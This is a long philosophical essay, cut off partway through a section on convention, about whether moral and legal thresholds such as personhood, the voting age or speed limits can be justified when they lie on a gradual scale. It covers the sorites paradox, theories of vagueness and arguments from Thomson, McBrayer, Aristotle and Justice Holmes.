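# Arbitrary Lines in Ethics: Whether a Moral Boundary Must Be Sharp to Be Justified

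## What does the objection to arbitrary lines claim?

Many boundaries in ethics and law divide something that changes gradually. Fetuses develop and teenagers mature little by little, and animals differ by degrees in how well they think and feel. Yet at some point on each of these scales, people begin to treat a being differently, for example by granting it a right to life or a vote. The arbitrariness objection is that no such point is justified, because nobody can explain why the treatment should change exactly there and not slightly earlier or later. The objection comes up in debates about abortion, children's rights, the treatment of animals and the basis of human equality, and philosophers disagree about how much it proves.

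The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1971) gave a well-known statement of the objection in *A Defense of Abortion*, though she rejected it. She reported it as the most common argument for the view that a fetus is a person from conception. According to this argument, human development from conception into childhood is continuous, so anyone who picks a point and says that there is a person after it and none before it makes an arbitrary choice, one for which "in the nature of things no good reason can be given". Opponents of abortion concluded that the fetus is a person from conception, or at least that we had better say it is. Thomson replied that an acorn's growth into an oak is just as continuous, yet that gives no reason to think that an acorn is already an oak, or that we had better call it one.

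Thomson agreed that the prospects for drawing a good line "look dim". She suspected that the fetus becomes a person well before birth, since by the tenth week it already has a face, fingers, toes and detectable brain activity. But she held that a newly fertilised ovum is no more a person than an acorn is an oak. She therefore accepted much of what her opponents believed about lines while rejecting their conclusion. To see whether anyone can consistently do both, we need to define a few terms and then break the argument into steps.

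### The terms

A line, or threshold, is a point on a scale at which moral or legal treatment changes. McBrayer, in *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion*, mentions an American speed limit under which a driver gets a $120 ticket at 66 miles an hour but none at 65. A line is arbitrary, as the term is used here, when there isn't sufficient justification for putting it where it is rather than slightly higher or lower. Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status*, imagine a scale of autonomy, the capacity to direct one's own life. A theory on which a being starts to matter morally at degree 5 is arbitrary if there is no principled reason to choose 5 over 4 or 6.

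Arbitrariness is different from vagueness, since an arbitrary line such as the speed limit can be sharp. A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. More information can settle some doubtful cases. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can work out his body mass index. But we already know the man's height, and no further measurement would settle whether he is tall. The same entry treats the question of when a fertilised egg develops into a person as another that more information cannot settle.

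Lawmakers can give a vague word a precise legal definition. "Child" is vague in ordinary English, but the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child defines a child as anyone under eighteen, unless national law sets the age of majority earlier. The everyday word remains vague, and a speaker cannot make it mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending that meaning.

A being has moral status when others have moral obligations to it or about it. A dog has some moral status if its suffering is a reason not to hurt it, regardless of the effects on anyone else, whereas nobody needs to justify cutting off a fingernail, which has none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, full moral status brings a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it, even to benefit others, and all beings with full moral status have it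 equally.

In this debate, a person is a being with full moral status. Being human is a matter of biology, and McBrayer follows the philosopher Mary Anne Warren in holding that there could be humans who are not persons and persons who are not human. Older writing often treats the two as the same. Thomson does so when she states her opponents' premise, and Wertheimer (1971), in *Understanding the Abortion Argument*, treats "human being" and "person" as practically interchangeable. A status-conferring property is a feature that gives a being its moral status. Common candidates are sentience, the capacity to feel, and rational agency, the capacity to act on reasons. Most of the candidates come in degrees, which makes it hard to say where moral status begins.

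### The argument step by step

With these words in hand, the objection runs as follows:

1. The change is gradual: between the two ends of the scale lie many stages, each only minutely different from the next.
2. No tiny step matters morally: if a being deserves a certain treatment at one stage, it deserves the same treatment at the neighbouring stage.
3. So nobody can defend any exact point as the place where treatment should change.
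4. So nobody should draw a line there.

Step 1 alone does not rule out a justified line. Water cools gradually but freezes at a definite temperature, which chemistry can explain. Test scores rise one mark at a time, but the examiners' rules set a pass mark. Floris and Timmer use these examples to show that a sharp line on a smooth scale is defensible only if a law of nature or a social rule accounts for it. They argue that neither can justify such a line for moral status. No natural law fixes how much cognitive ability makes a being matter, and they do not trust social convention to settle the question, since conventions have supported prejudice about who counts.

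The objection depends mainly on step 2, the tolerance premise. Applying it repeatedly to move from a clear case to an absurd conclusion produces a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. The premise has two versions. In the version about words, a tiny step never changes whether "person" applies. In the version about verdicts, a tiny step never justifies a change in how we may treat someone.

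The acorn reply is strongest against the version about words. Thomson gave an argument of the same form with true premises about trees and a false conclusion, so something in the form must be faulty, though she did not say what. Wertheimer, writing in the same year, saw why this might not move opponents of abortion. They do not call acorns oaks either, but little depends on what we call an acorn, whereas for most people in the dispute, what we call a fetus settles whether one may kill it.

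Wertheimer therefore had his conservative, the opponent of abortion, issue a moral challenge. The liberal must name the earliest stage at which it becomes wrong to kill the developing human for any reason short of saving another life. The liberal must then find a difference between that stage and the one just before it that is big enough to justify forbidding the killing at one and permitting it at the other. Wertheimer was inclined to think that no two neighbouring stages differ by that much. He added that if the conservative had only the small steps to rely on, the case would be no better than a proof that Richard Nixon was bald. In his view, the stakes distinguish it both from the argument about baldness and from the choice of an eighteenth or twenty-first birthday for conferring legal rights, where a less arbitrary measure of maturity might burden society more than the injustice it removed.

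Objectors rarely state the premise that takes them from step 3 to step 4, which is that a line is unacceptable unless someone can defend its exact position. Floris and Timmer's version of the objection ends at step 3. They argue that if a being needs a sufficient degree of some property to have moral status, then some degree *x* is enough and a slightly lower degree, *x* − 1, is not. Nothing motivates the difference, so any threshold is arbitrary. They accept this result and also hold that we cannot do without thresholds. Their position is coherent because an arbitrary threshold is unacceptable only if the further premise is true. Thomson's position is coherent for a similar reason, since one can give up on finding the point where personhood begins and still be sure that the ovum is not a person.

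### Three places the argument has led

Someone who accepts all four steps learns only what not to do. Those who rely on the argument have reached different conclusions about what to believe or do instead.

Thomson's opponents concluded that the two ends of the scale do not differ, so the embryo is as much a person as the child. They kept the concept of a person and applied it to the whole of development. Lee Kerckhove and Sara Waller, whose paper McBrayer sets out to refute, concluded instead that the concept is too vague to be of any use in the abortion debate. The two conclusions are incompatible, because if the concept is useless, the claim that an embryo is a person is no more useful than the claim that it isn't. Howard Cohen, a defender of equal rights for children, objected to the rule rather than the concept when he argued that any line based on age can be exposed as arbitrary. A reader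 could agree with Cohen and want the age rule gone, but still think that "child" is a useful word and that a 4-year-old is very unlike a 40-year-old.

Each of these conclusions depends on a different assumption. The claim that the ends are alike requires the tolerance premise to hold at every step, with no loss along the way. Dismissing the concept requires assuming that a moral concept must be precise, or at least immune to sorites arguments, before it can guide anyone. The case against a rule depends on the assumption that a rule must be justifiable to the people just on either side of it by pointing to a difference between them. A defender of lines could accept any one of these assumptions and reject the others.

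### The steps run both ways

McBrayer shows how little this step-by-step reasoning settles by running it in both directions. The first argument starts with a sixteen-year-old, who is clearly a person. Since a moment makes no difference, she was also a person a moment earlier, and so on back to conception, so the embryo was a person. The second argument starts at conception and assumes that a fertilised ovum is not a person. A moment later it is still not a person, and so on forward, so the sixteen-year-old is not a person either.

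Both walks rely on the same tolerance premise but reach contradictory conclusions. Anyone who keeps the premise has to give up one of the starting points, and steps 1 to 4 don't establish which. An opponent of abortion who walks backwards from the teenager has already decided to hold the teenager's status fixed and revise the ovum's. That decision may be sensible, but it needs its own reasons. Unlike the acorn reply, the forward walk reaches a plainly false conclusion in a case where the stakes are very high, which shows that the argument's flaw isn't limited to examples about trees.

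Wertheimer came to a related view by watching how people argue. Liberals compare an embryo with an adult and point to the enormous difference, while conservatives compare each stage of development with the next and point to the resemblance. He regarded these as one argument that "can be pointed in either of two directions", and thought that how people respond to the facts of development leads them one way or the other, though both sides may know those facts equally well. This is a claim about persuasion more than about the logic of small steps, but it supports the same suspicion that the argument's direction comes from the person making it.

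The line between children and adults shows the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* describes two ways to deny that adults have a capacity for choice that children lack. One is to set the standard low, so that expressing a preference is enough and even fairly young children qualify. The other is to set it high, requiring full understanding, consistent desires and independence from one's surroundings, so that perhaps no adult qualifies. Either standard removes the difference between the age groups, but the low one would give nearly everyone the vote and the high one would give it to nobody. The objection therefore supports, at most, treating people on both sides of a line alike, and doesn't determine how they should be treated.

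### Complaints that sound the same

Critics also call a line arbitrary when they think it is based on the wrong property. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, objects to basing moral status on membership of the human species, because he regards shared biology as morally irrelevant. Choosing a better property would answer that complaint. The arbitrariness objection arises only after the relevant property has been settled. It applies to Singer's own suggestion, "having a certain level of cognitive ability", because one can still ask how much ability is required and why slightly less would not be enough.

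Another complaint concerns differences above the line. Suppose a theory gives equal status to everyone who has sophisticated mental capacities to some minimum degree. Richard Arneson and others ask why differences in capacity should then stop counting. On such a theory, the difference between a mouse and a dolphin may matter while the difference between a young child and an adult does not. Floris and Timmer call this the variations objection and distinguish it from their own topic because it challenges the equality of those above the line, not the line's location. A theorist could answer Arneson's complaint by letting status keep rising above the minimum, but the minimum itself would be just as hard to defend.

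Ebert (2018) argues in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism* that the line between equals and unequals is unavoidably arbitrary, and that it attaches a momentous difference in moral status to an insignificant difference in fact. The first problem can occur without the second, since a line might be just as arbitrary but do little harm if hardly anything changed when a being crossed it.

The most damaging confusion in practice is between "this line is in the wrong place" and "any line is wrong". Someone who wants to lower the voting age from 18 to 16 is making the first complaint, which assumes that there are reasons to draw the line in one place rather than another. Clearly there are some. Almost everyone agrees that 3 is too young to vote and that 30 is too late to start, and Floris and Timmer suggest that argument might narrow the range to between 16 and 21. A reformer may also say that the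 state should test each person's competence instead of using age, but the test would still need a pass mark, and the objection to arbitrary lines applies to that too.

The general complaint applies wherever the line is placed. A person aged 17 years and 11 months differs very little from one aged 18 years and 1 month, and if the voting age drops to 16, the same is true of two people a month on either side of their sixteenth birthday. Shelly Kagan, who thinks that moral status varies with a being's mental capacities, makes this complaint about a cutoff for autonomy. He finds "the very idea of this sort of sharp cutoff point" unjustified, so moving the cutoff would not answer his objection. He proposes having no cutoff, so that any autonomy at all gives a being some standing, and more of it brings stronger rights.

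## Does a gradual change erase the difference between its ends?

Kagan gives up the cutoff but keeps the difference between a being with no autonomy and one with a great deal. Thomson's opponents went further and denied any difference in status between the embryo and the child. Their reasoning is much older than the abortion debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), scholars usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and the ancient Sceptics used it to attack the Stoics' claims to knowledge.

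### The argument in formal steps

The original example is a heap of sand or grain. McBrayer sets it out as a long chain of small inferences, which runs roughly like this:

1. One grain of sand doesn't make a heap.
2. If one grain doesn't make a heap, neither do two.
3. So two grains don't make a heap.
4. If two grains don't make a heap, neither do three.
5. So three grains don't make a heap, and so on, until we reach the last line: 10,000 grains don't make a heap.

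Each "so" uses modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". It is about as safe as a rule of reasoning can be. A single general premise, the tolerance premise for "heap", can replace the thousands of "if" premises: for every number *n*, if *n* grains don't make a heap, then *n* + 1 grains don't.

Other words will do as well as "heap" if they meet three conditions. We need a series of cases, in order, along the scale that decides whether the word applies. Neighbours in the series must differ only minutely. And the word must apply at one end and not at the other. McBrayer's two arguments about personhood fit this pattern, given his assumptions about the ovum and the 16-year-old. Let *t* count moments from conception, and let *T* be a moment when the human in question is 16. Forwards from conception, the argument is:

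1. This human is not a person at moment 0.
2. For every moment *t*, if this human is not a person at *t*, then this human is not a person at *t* + 1.
3. So this human is not a person at *T*.

Backwards from age 16, it is:

1. This human is a person at *T*.
2. For every moment *t*, if this human is a person at *t* + 1, then this human is a person at *t*.
3. So this human is a person at moment 0.

The tolerance premises in these two arguments are the same claim in standard logic, although they look different. Each rules out only a human who is not a person at one moment and is a person at the next. By itself, that claim implies only that if the 16-year-old is a person, then so was the ovum.

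The problem arises even without the word "person". In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty applies the argument directly to a judgment about what we may do. Suppose we may destroy a single-cell zygote rather than a cat. A millisecond of development surely can't change which of the two we may destroy. But enough milliseconds turn the zygote into a three-year-old child, so it would follow that we may kill the child rather than the cat.

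### From no sharp line to no difference

The simplest mistake in this area is the line-drawing fallacy, which the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Drawing the Line* defines as inferring that two kinds of thing don't really differ because nobody can draw a definite line between them. No precise line separates day from night, but two in the afternoon is day and two in the morning is night. Nobody can say exactly which weapons the law should allow, though hunting rifles and nuclear warheads are easy to tell apart. The chapter adds that some places to draw a line are still worse than others. For example, it is a mistake to count one in the afternoon as night.

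Some opponents of abortion accept this criticism. In *The Sorites Paradox as it Pertains to Personhood*, a blog post for the campaign group Secular Pro-Life, Clinton Wilcox concedes that one common argument on his own side commits the fallacy. The argument starts from a newborn, whom everyone in the conversation accepts as a person, and works back from birth one day at a time. Wilcox prefers to say that personhood depends on having a human nature, which he thinks a being either has or lacks, not by degrees. The claim that human nature is the property that matters needs its own defence.

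The English philosopher Samuel Clarke had made the point about ethics in general in 1704-5. He was answering people, above all Thomas Hobbes, who denied any natural difference between right and wrong, and who could point out that it's hard to say exactly where one stops and the other starts. In a passage that Dougherty quotes, Clarke imagines two colours blending so gradually that even a skilful eye can't tell where one ends and the other begins, though the colours at the two ends may be as unlike as white and black. He thought right and wrong may likewise be hard to separate in a few perplexing cases and yet be "totally and essentially different". One of his examples was a Spartan law that let the young steal. People could dispute whether that law was unjust, since the members of a society may agree to hold their property on whatever terms they like. But Clarke thought nobody in their right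 mind would dispute that a law letting everyone rob and murder whomever they met was unjust.

Clarke's comparison shows that the two ends of a scale can differ even when the change between them is gradual. It can't show that the ends of any particular scale do differ, and for that Clarke relied on clear cases such as murder. Someone who believes that a person exists from conception can accept everything he says about paint and reply that the unborn are as much persons at the start of pregnancy as at the end.

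Naming the fallacy also doesn't resolve the paradox. The sorites argument reaches its conclusion by modus ponens from a premise about tiny steps, not by jumping from "no line" to "no difference", so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with the premise, the starting point or the logic. The premise is the obvious one to doubt. For "child", it says that if someone is a child on one day, they are still a child on the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, the logician George Boolos pointed out that this premise already implies the ludicrous claim that if a one-day-old is a child, then so is a person who has lived 36,500 days, or about a century.

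In standard logic, the premise is hard to reject. If it is false that every day of childhood is followed by another day of childhood, then childhood has a last day. Rejecting the premise therefore seems to require a sharp boundary that hardly anyone believes in, but accepting it implies that a hundred-year-old is still a child. Philosophers have proposed many solutions, and McBrayer applies three of the main ones to personhood.

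### Three ways to block the argument

Epistemicists hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary and that we can't discover where it is. On this view, one of the "if" premises is false, so the argument fails. Timothy Williamson, whose book *Vagueness* (1994) is the best-known defence of epistemicism, explains our ignorance by the way words get their meanings. The boundary of "child" depends on how a whole community of speakers uses the word, and nobody could gather all the facts about that use or work out what follows from them. Even a correct guess wouldn't count as knowledge. If childhood ended with day 6,000, someone who called a person of exactly that age a child would be right by luck, because they would have said the same about a person one day older.

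The view has the major advantage of requiring no change to logic, and it can also be defended with an argument about betting. Suppose you bet, separately for each day of a person's life, that childhood does not end on that day. Each bet would feel safe. But if you won them all, the person would never have stopped being a child, so you must have lost one. It seems that you should give each day a tiny chance of being the boundary, and that the tolerance premise comes from rounding those chances down to zero. A critic can answer that some of the bets have no winner, as someone who denies the hidden boundary would expect.

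A boundary this sharp is very hard to believe in. As McBrayer puts it, one hair separates the bald from the rest, and one second of intellectual development separates the competent from the incompetent. Even epistemicists grant that this is counterintuitive. Dougherty's example of the zygote and the cat raises a further problem for ethics. There will be two embryos, one microscopically more developed than the other, such that we may destroy only the less developed one to save a cat. We usually think there is an enormous moral difference between permissibly and impermissibly ending a human life, but we might start to doubt this if the difference can depend on such a tiny change in development.

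Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine (1975), think a word is vague when speakers have not fully settled its meaning. Speakers have never decided exactly where "child" stops applying, for example, and they could do so in many acceptable ways, each of which is a precisification of the word. A sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every precisification, and otherwise neither. Suppose "child" has only three precisifications, on which childhood ends at the thirteenth, sixteenth or eighteenth birthday. A 5-year-old is a child on all three and a 40-year-old on none. A 15-year-old is a child on two of the three, so "a 15-year-old is a child" is neither true nor false.

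The sentence "childhood ends on some birthday" is true on all three precisifications, so it is true. But "childhood ends on the sixteenth birthday" is true on only one of them, and the same goes for the other two birthdays. The sorites argument fails because its tolerance premise is false on every precisification, and therefore false, even though we can't say of any single step that it is false.

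Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Normally, if there is a thief in the room, then some particular person in the room is the thief. Supervaluationists say that there is a last day of childhood, but that it isn't true of any particular day that it is the last. Critics question whether they really mean that there is a last day. Supervaluationists must also restrict some familiar forms of argument, such as proving a claim false by deriving a contradiction from it. And they still need to explain which precisifications are acceptable, a gap that matters a good deal in the abortion debate. If one side thinks that "person" could acceptably apply from conception and the other thinks it couldn't, the theory offers no way to decide between them.

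Degree theorists let truth itself come in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Divide the time from conception to age 16 into 1,000 equal steps of about six days each. Suppose that "this human is not a person" starts out completely true and loses 0.001 at every step. It is then true to degree 0.999 after one step, 0.5 after 500 and 0 after 1,000. On a standard rule, a conditional is completely true unless its second part is less true than its first, in which case it falls short of 1 by the difference between them. Each of the 1,000 conditionals in the forward argument therefore has the value

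1 − 0.001 = 0.999.

That is so close to complete truth that we hardly hesitate to accept it. But the shortfalls add up to

1,000 × 0.001 = 1,

which is the whole distance from truth to falsity. A carpenter who measures each plank against the one before, and cuts it a millimetre too short, makes the same kind of mistake. No single plank looks wrong, but the last of 1,000 is a metre shorter than it should be.

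The losses of truth needn't be equal. Shapiro's *primer on vagueness*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, describes a line of 1,000 men running from the clearly bald to the clearly not bald. The first few and last few conditionals ("if this man is bald, so is the next") are completely true, and none has a truth value below 0.998. Since the losses must still add up to 1, at least 500 of the conditionals must be less than completely true.

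Degree theorists disagree about whether to call the argument valid. If validity only requires that completely true premises lead to a completely true conclusion, the argument is valid but has premises that are slightly less than completely true. Kenton Machina (1976) suggested instead that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. By that standard, the reasoning fails at the second step, where two premises that are each true to degree 0.999 lead to a conclusion that is true to degree 0.998.

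The theory has odd results in the middle of the scale. When "this is a person" is half true, so is "this is not a person", and under the usual rules so is "this is a person and not a person", which ought to be completely false. It is also unclear what would make a statement true to degree 0.437 rather than 0.438. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", and a theory meant to remove one sharp line does seem to have introduced a great many.

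Dorothy Edgington avoids the half-true contradiction by making her degrees, which she calls verities, obey the laws of probability, under which a contradiction always gets 0. In a valid argument, the conclusion's verity can fall short of 1 by at most the sum of the premises' shortfalls, so 1,000 premises at 0.999 can still lead to a conclusion at 0. Decock and Douven (2017) observed that Edgington hadn't explained where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities, and tried to explain both by how our concepts relate to one another.

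### What the three theories agree on

The tolerance premise is not completely true on any of these theories. Epistemicists and supervaluationists call it false, and degree theorists call it very slightly less than completely true. All three theories also leave the clear cases unchanged. The 16-year-old is a person, and if the ovum wasn't one to begin with, no series of tiny steps can change that. So a gradual change doesn't erase the difference between its ends, whichever of these theories we accept. Supervaluationists and degree theorists also face the problem of higher-order vagueness, since there seems to be no sharp point at which a statement stops being completely true, but this problem concerns the edges of the grey area and doesn't affect the cases far outside it.

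This weakens one kind of slippery-slope argument. In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson describes an argument that if abortion is permissible soon after conception, it must be permissible a moment later, and so on until just before birth. Since that conclusion is supposed to be absurd, the argument goes, abortion is never permissible. This keeps the tolerance premise and rejects the starting point, that abortion is permissible soon after conception. Asgeirsson thinks this is a mistake, because any workable solution to the paradox will reject the premise or the logic instead. A slippery-slope argument can still succeed if it predicts that people who accept one practice will come to accept the next, but that prediction needs evidence about how people behave, which the small steps alone don't provide.

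None of the three theories determines which cases are clear. McBrayer invites readers who dislike his examples to substitute their own. If a human were a person from conception, there would be no later change from non-person to person for the theories to explain.

Diana Raffman, a philosopher who works on vagueness, thinks that a premise with such consequences looks obvious because we confuse it with the true claim that we have to judge two neighbouring cases alike when we look at them side by side. People who judge cases one at a time do switch at some point, and they then change their judgement of some earlier cases too. Someone who moves along a row of patches from blue to green and then turns back will call some patches green that they called blue a moment earlier. Raffman and two psychologists confirmed this prediction in an experiment. What a speaker says about a patch in the middle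 depends partly on which end they have come from. If moral judgement works the same way, we should be wary of a verdict on a borderline case when somebody has led us to it step by step.

### Is a vague concept useless in moral argument?

Kerckhove and Waller, in *Fetal Personhood and the Sorites Paradox* (1998), put the blame on the concept. McBrayer reconstructs their case in roughly these steps:

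1. A concept is useful in moral argument only if it is precise or the sorites paradox has a solution.
2. The concept of a person is not precise.
3. The sorites paradox has no solution.
4. So the concept of a person is useless in moral argument.

To support step 2, they argue that no better definition would help. If we measure personhood by something physical, such as the number of cells, we get a continuum, and so a new sorites argument. If we choose something that isn't physical, judgements about who has it "cannot be confirmed or disconfirmed by appeal to facts", in words that Secular Pro-Life quotes. Step 1 rests on the forward and backward arguments. If both hold, the same human is both a person and not a person, and any moral decision that depends on the concept of personhood is incoherent.

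McBrayer replies that step 1 is a claim about every concept, so a single counterexample refutes it, and he gives several. If a certain number of unkind remarks to a child isn't verbal abuse, then one more won't make it so, and it seems that no number ever could. If a certain speed is safe, so is a speed one mile an hour faster, which would mean that no speed is reckless. Someone very slightly less developed than a competent person must be competent too, and repeating this reasoning would show that everyone is. "Abuse", "reckless" and "competent" are all vague, and philosophers still disagree about how to solve the paradox. But we rely on these words to condemn cruelty, punish dangerous drivers and decide who may make their own choices, and it would be foolish to give them up.

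This is a good reply to the claim that vague concepts are useless, but a weaker defence of their coherence, because a concept might be useful without being coherent. Michael Dummett argued in 1975 that vague words for what we can observe, such as colour words, are incoherent. The rules for using them seem to require the same word for any two shades that we can't tell apart, yet a long enough row of shades, each indistinguishable from the next, leads from one colour to another. If Dummett was right, people could still use colour words to choose paint and follow traffic lights, as long as they kept to clear cases and didn't reason step by step along the row. The word "abuse" might likewise be useful even if it is incoherent.

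This doesn't help Kerckhove and Waller much. If an incoherent concept can be useful, showing that "person" is incoherent doesn't show that it is useless. But they could hold a moral concept to a higher standard than a colour chart. When a court takes a child away from a parent because of abuse, it has to be true that the parent abused the child, not just useful to say so. It's hard to see how that could be true if the concept of abuse is incoherent.

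So a lot depends on step 3, the weakest part of their argument. They survey the best-known solutions, find fault with each and conclude that there isn't one. But an argument can be unsound even when people disagree about where it goes wrong. A pupil who sees a proof that 1 = 2 can be sure that it contains a mistake before spotting the division by zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists of vagueness expect a solution partly because we use vague words successfully all the time and rarely end up in absurdity. McBrayer's examples give more modest help here, since the successful use of "abuse" and "reckless" is some evidence, though not proof, that these words are coherent.

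The deeper disagreement is over whether tolerance is part of what "person" means. If nobody can understand the word without accepting that a moment never makes a difference, then its own rules contradict each other and Kerckhove and Waller are right about its coherence. If tolerance is only a very good approximation that we mistake for a rule, the concept escapes their objection. Responses to Boolos's example favour the second view, because when speakers see that the premise would make a hundred-year-old a child, they give up the premise and keep using the word "child" as before.

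Kerckhove and Waller also make an exception for tables, books and cars that is hard to justify. They don't want to deny that these things exist, and they would keep the concepts because we can define them by stipulation "without ethical worries". McBrayer objects in a footnote that a logical defect in vague words would affect "book" as much as "person". If a stipulated definition fixes "book", it would also fix "person", however clumsily. Kerckhove and Waller are surely right that a bad definition of "person" could do terrible harm and a bad definition of "book" very little. But that is a worry about where to draw the line and who will suffer for it, and it gives us no reason to think the concept is incoherent.

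McBrayer's examples make the problem look easier than it is. Most people agree about the clear cases of reckless driving, but in the abortion debate they disagree about which cases are clear cases of a person. Some think an early embryo is obviously a person, and others think it obviously isn't. Kerckhove and Waller treat such disagreement as a sign that the word is vague, but it may not be one, since each side can be certain of its answer. Still, the disagreement limits the concept's use. "Person" may settle how we must treat a 16-year-old but leave much of pregnancy in dispute, and McBrayer admits that the cases that matter most in this debate are the tricky ones in the middle.

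### The view that vague words apply to nothing

McBrayer thinks Kerckhove and Waller are committed to more than they intend. If "person" is incoherent, strictly speaking there are no persons. In 1979, Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler each defended a view of this kind for all vague words. On their view there are no heaps, and nobody is bald, rich or poor.

This view is more defensible than it may seem. Unger and Wheeler wanted to keep ordinary logic and didn't believe in hidden boundaries, so they kept the tolerance premise and could question only the starting points of sorites arguments. They couldn't accept every such argument, because the arguments come in pairs, and everyone would turn out to be both bald and not bald. So they accepted only the arguments that conclude a word applies to nothing. On their view, a million grains don't make a heap, and the opposite argument fails because it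 starts from the false premise that they do. Unger also had a reply to the objection that we get on well with such words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he granted it is useful to talk as if there were children, but insisted that "child" applies to nobody.

Asgeirsson argues that anyone who answers the paradox by rejecting its starting points must say that nothing is permissible, because "permissible" is as vague as "heap". They must also say that nothing is obligatory, because "obligatory" is vague too. Asgeirsson makes these claims consistent by distinguishing two senses of permission. Nothing is permissible in the strong sense, which requires more than the absence of an obligation, but everything is permissible in the weak sense, which requires only that absence. An opponent of abortion who answered the paradox this way would therefore have to deny that there is a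 duty not to kill a fetus or anyone else.

To accept all this, we would have to be more confident that a single grain or moment never makes a difference than that children exist. The main evidence for this claim, the tolerance premise, is that it looks right whenever we compare two neighbouring cases. But it would look just as right if each step were true only to degree 0.999, or if, as Raffman suggests, we were confusing it with a rule about cases seen side by side.

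## Can a line be justified when its exact position is not?

The clear cases survive the sorites argument, but lawmakers and doctors also have to deal with the cases in between. They must often decide where treatment will change, even if no fact about children or persons singles out one point. The arbitrariness objection tells them to defend the exact point or give up the line. But there are really three questions to ask about any line:

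1. Purpose: why have a line at all?
2. Range: which positions for it would be defensible?
3. Point: why this position and not another one in the range?

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, quoted on the economics website Econlib, gives the example of the American Homestead Act of 1862, which let families claim up to 160 acres after living on the land for five years. No theory of property rights requires 160 acres rather than 180, or five years rather than three. But Zwolinski thinks such a theory does limit the options, and the rule that nobody may claim land where someone else already lives matters a lot. The most serious moral objection to the Act concerns that rule rather than the acreage, because the government had taken much of the homestead land from Native American peoples.

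### Picking a point

Speed limits show why a line can be justified when its exact position isn't. According to Anneli Jefferson's survey *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30. A town that refused to set any limit until someone proved that 30 was better than 32 would have more road deaths. The reasons for having a limit are therefore also reasons to pick one of the suitable numbers, even though they don't favour any one of them over the others. The town owes drivers an argument for having a limit and for setting it nearer 30 than 60, but it can explain choosing 30 over 32 just by saying that it had to pick a number.

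The limit is still arbitrary, but that doesn't make it unacceptable. The objection relies on the unstated premise that we must defend a line's exact position. That premise is false whenever we need a line and several positions would serve equally well.

Some distinctions don't need a line. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined someone looking for the Prime Mammal, the first true mammal, born to a mother that wasn't quite one. We could define mammals by ten features and search for the first animal with all ten, but we could just as well choose eight or seventeen. Dennett advised us to stop looking. Evolution produced undeniable mammals gradually, and even scientists who study lakes don't need an exact boundary between a lake and a pond. As Econlib points out, we can't always take this advice, because deciding every case on its merits may take too many resources. But anyone who proposes a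 line should first explain what would go wrong without it.

The range also has to be justified, and its edges will usually be vague. There is no exact speed at which a limit for a residential street stops being reasonable. This matters little if the town picks a speed well inside the range, since 30 can be clearly acceptable even if it's unclear whether 40 is. But if people disagree about the whole range, as they do about when killing a fetus becomes wrong, arguing that some point must be picked won't resolve their disagreement.

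### From Aristotle to Justice Holmes

In Book V, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle divides political justice into a natural part, which has the same force everywhere, and a legal part, which covers matters that are indifferent until a community lays down a rule. His examples include setting a prisoner's ransom at one mina, a sum of silver, and sacrificing a goat rather than two sheep. Offering two sheep is not wrong before the community adopts the rule, but afterwards it breaks a binding rule, even though the community could have chosen a different one.

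Thomas Aquinas wrote in the *Summa Theologiae* that human laws can come from natural law in two ways. Some are conclusions, as the rule against killing follows from the principle that we should harm nobody. Others fill in a general principle, as a builder gives the general idea of a house a particular shape, though the builder's freedom has limits because a house needs a way in. An example of the second kind is a law that sets a punishment, since natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished but leaves people to decide how. Aquinas held that laws of this kind have only the force of human law, so breaking one is wrong because the community adopted it.

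Aristotle's examples are easier than the ones in dispute here. It makes little difference to anyone whether the rule calls for a goat or two sheep, whereas a voting age matters a great deal to people just below it. The reasons for a rule may not favor one point over another, even when the choice puts particular people at a disadvantage. The case for picking a point requires only that moving the line wouldn't remove this problem, because other people would then be just below it.

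Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes applied similar reasoning to tax law in his dissent in *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages but exempted loans due within five years. The majority of the US Supreme Court struck the tax down because it saw no good reason for the length of a loan to decide whether the mortgage was taxed. Holmes replied that once the law distinguishes between extremes such as night and day or childhood and maturity, it has to fix a point somewhere between them. Considered on its own, the point will look arbitrary, since one slightly to either side would have done nearly as well. But when a point is needed and there is no logical way to fix it exactly, he thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

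Holmes also defended the line's purpose, because he thought a state could reasonably tax the large transactions of the money market and spare small borrowers who mortgaged their homes for a short time. Kentucky used the length of the loan to tell them apart. The majority's real disagreement with him was over this distinction, since they would presumably have objected just as much to a line at four years or six. Holmes's standard is a rule for when judges should overrule legislators, and citizens can reasonably expect more of the legislators themselves. If there is good evidence that 32 is a safer limit than 30, legislators should choose 32, even though no court would call 30 unreasonable.

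### Can convention settle a moral boundary?

Morality has no legislature to pick a point, as Kentucky had, but Dougherty (2016) argues in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention* that a community can sometimes pick one without a legislature. He discusses acts that are indeterminately permissible, meaning neither clearly permissible nor clearly wrong, and he assumes that this isn't just because we are ignorant of a hidden boundary.

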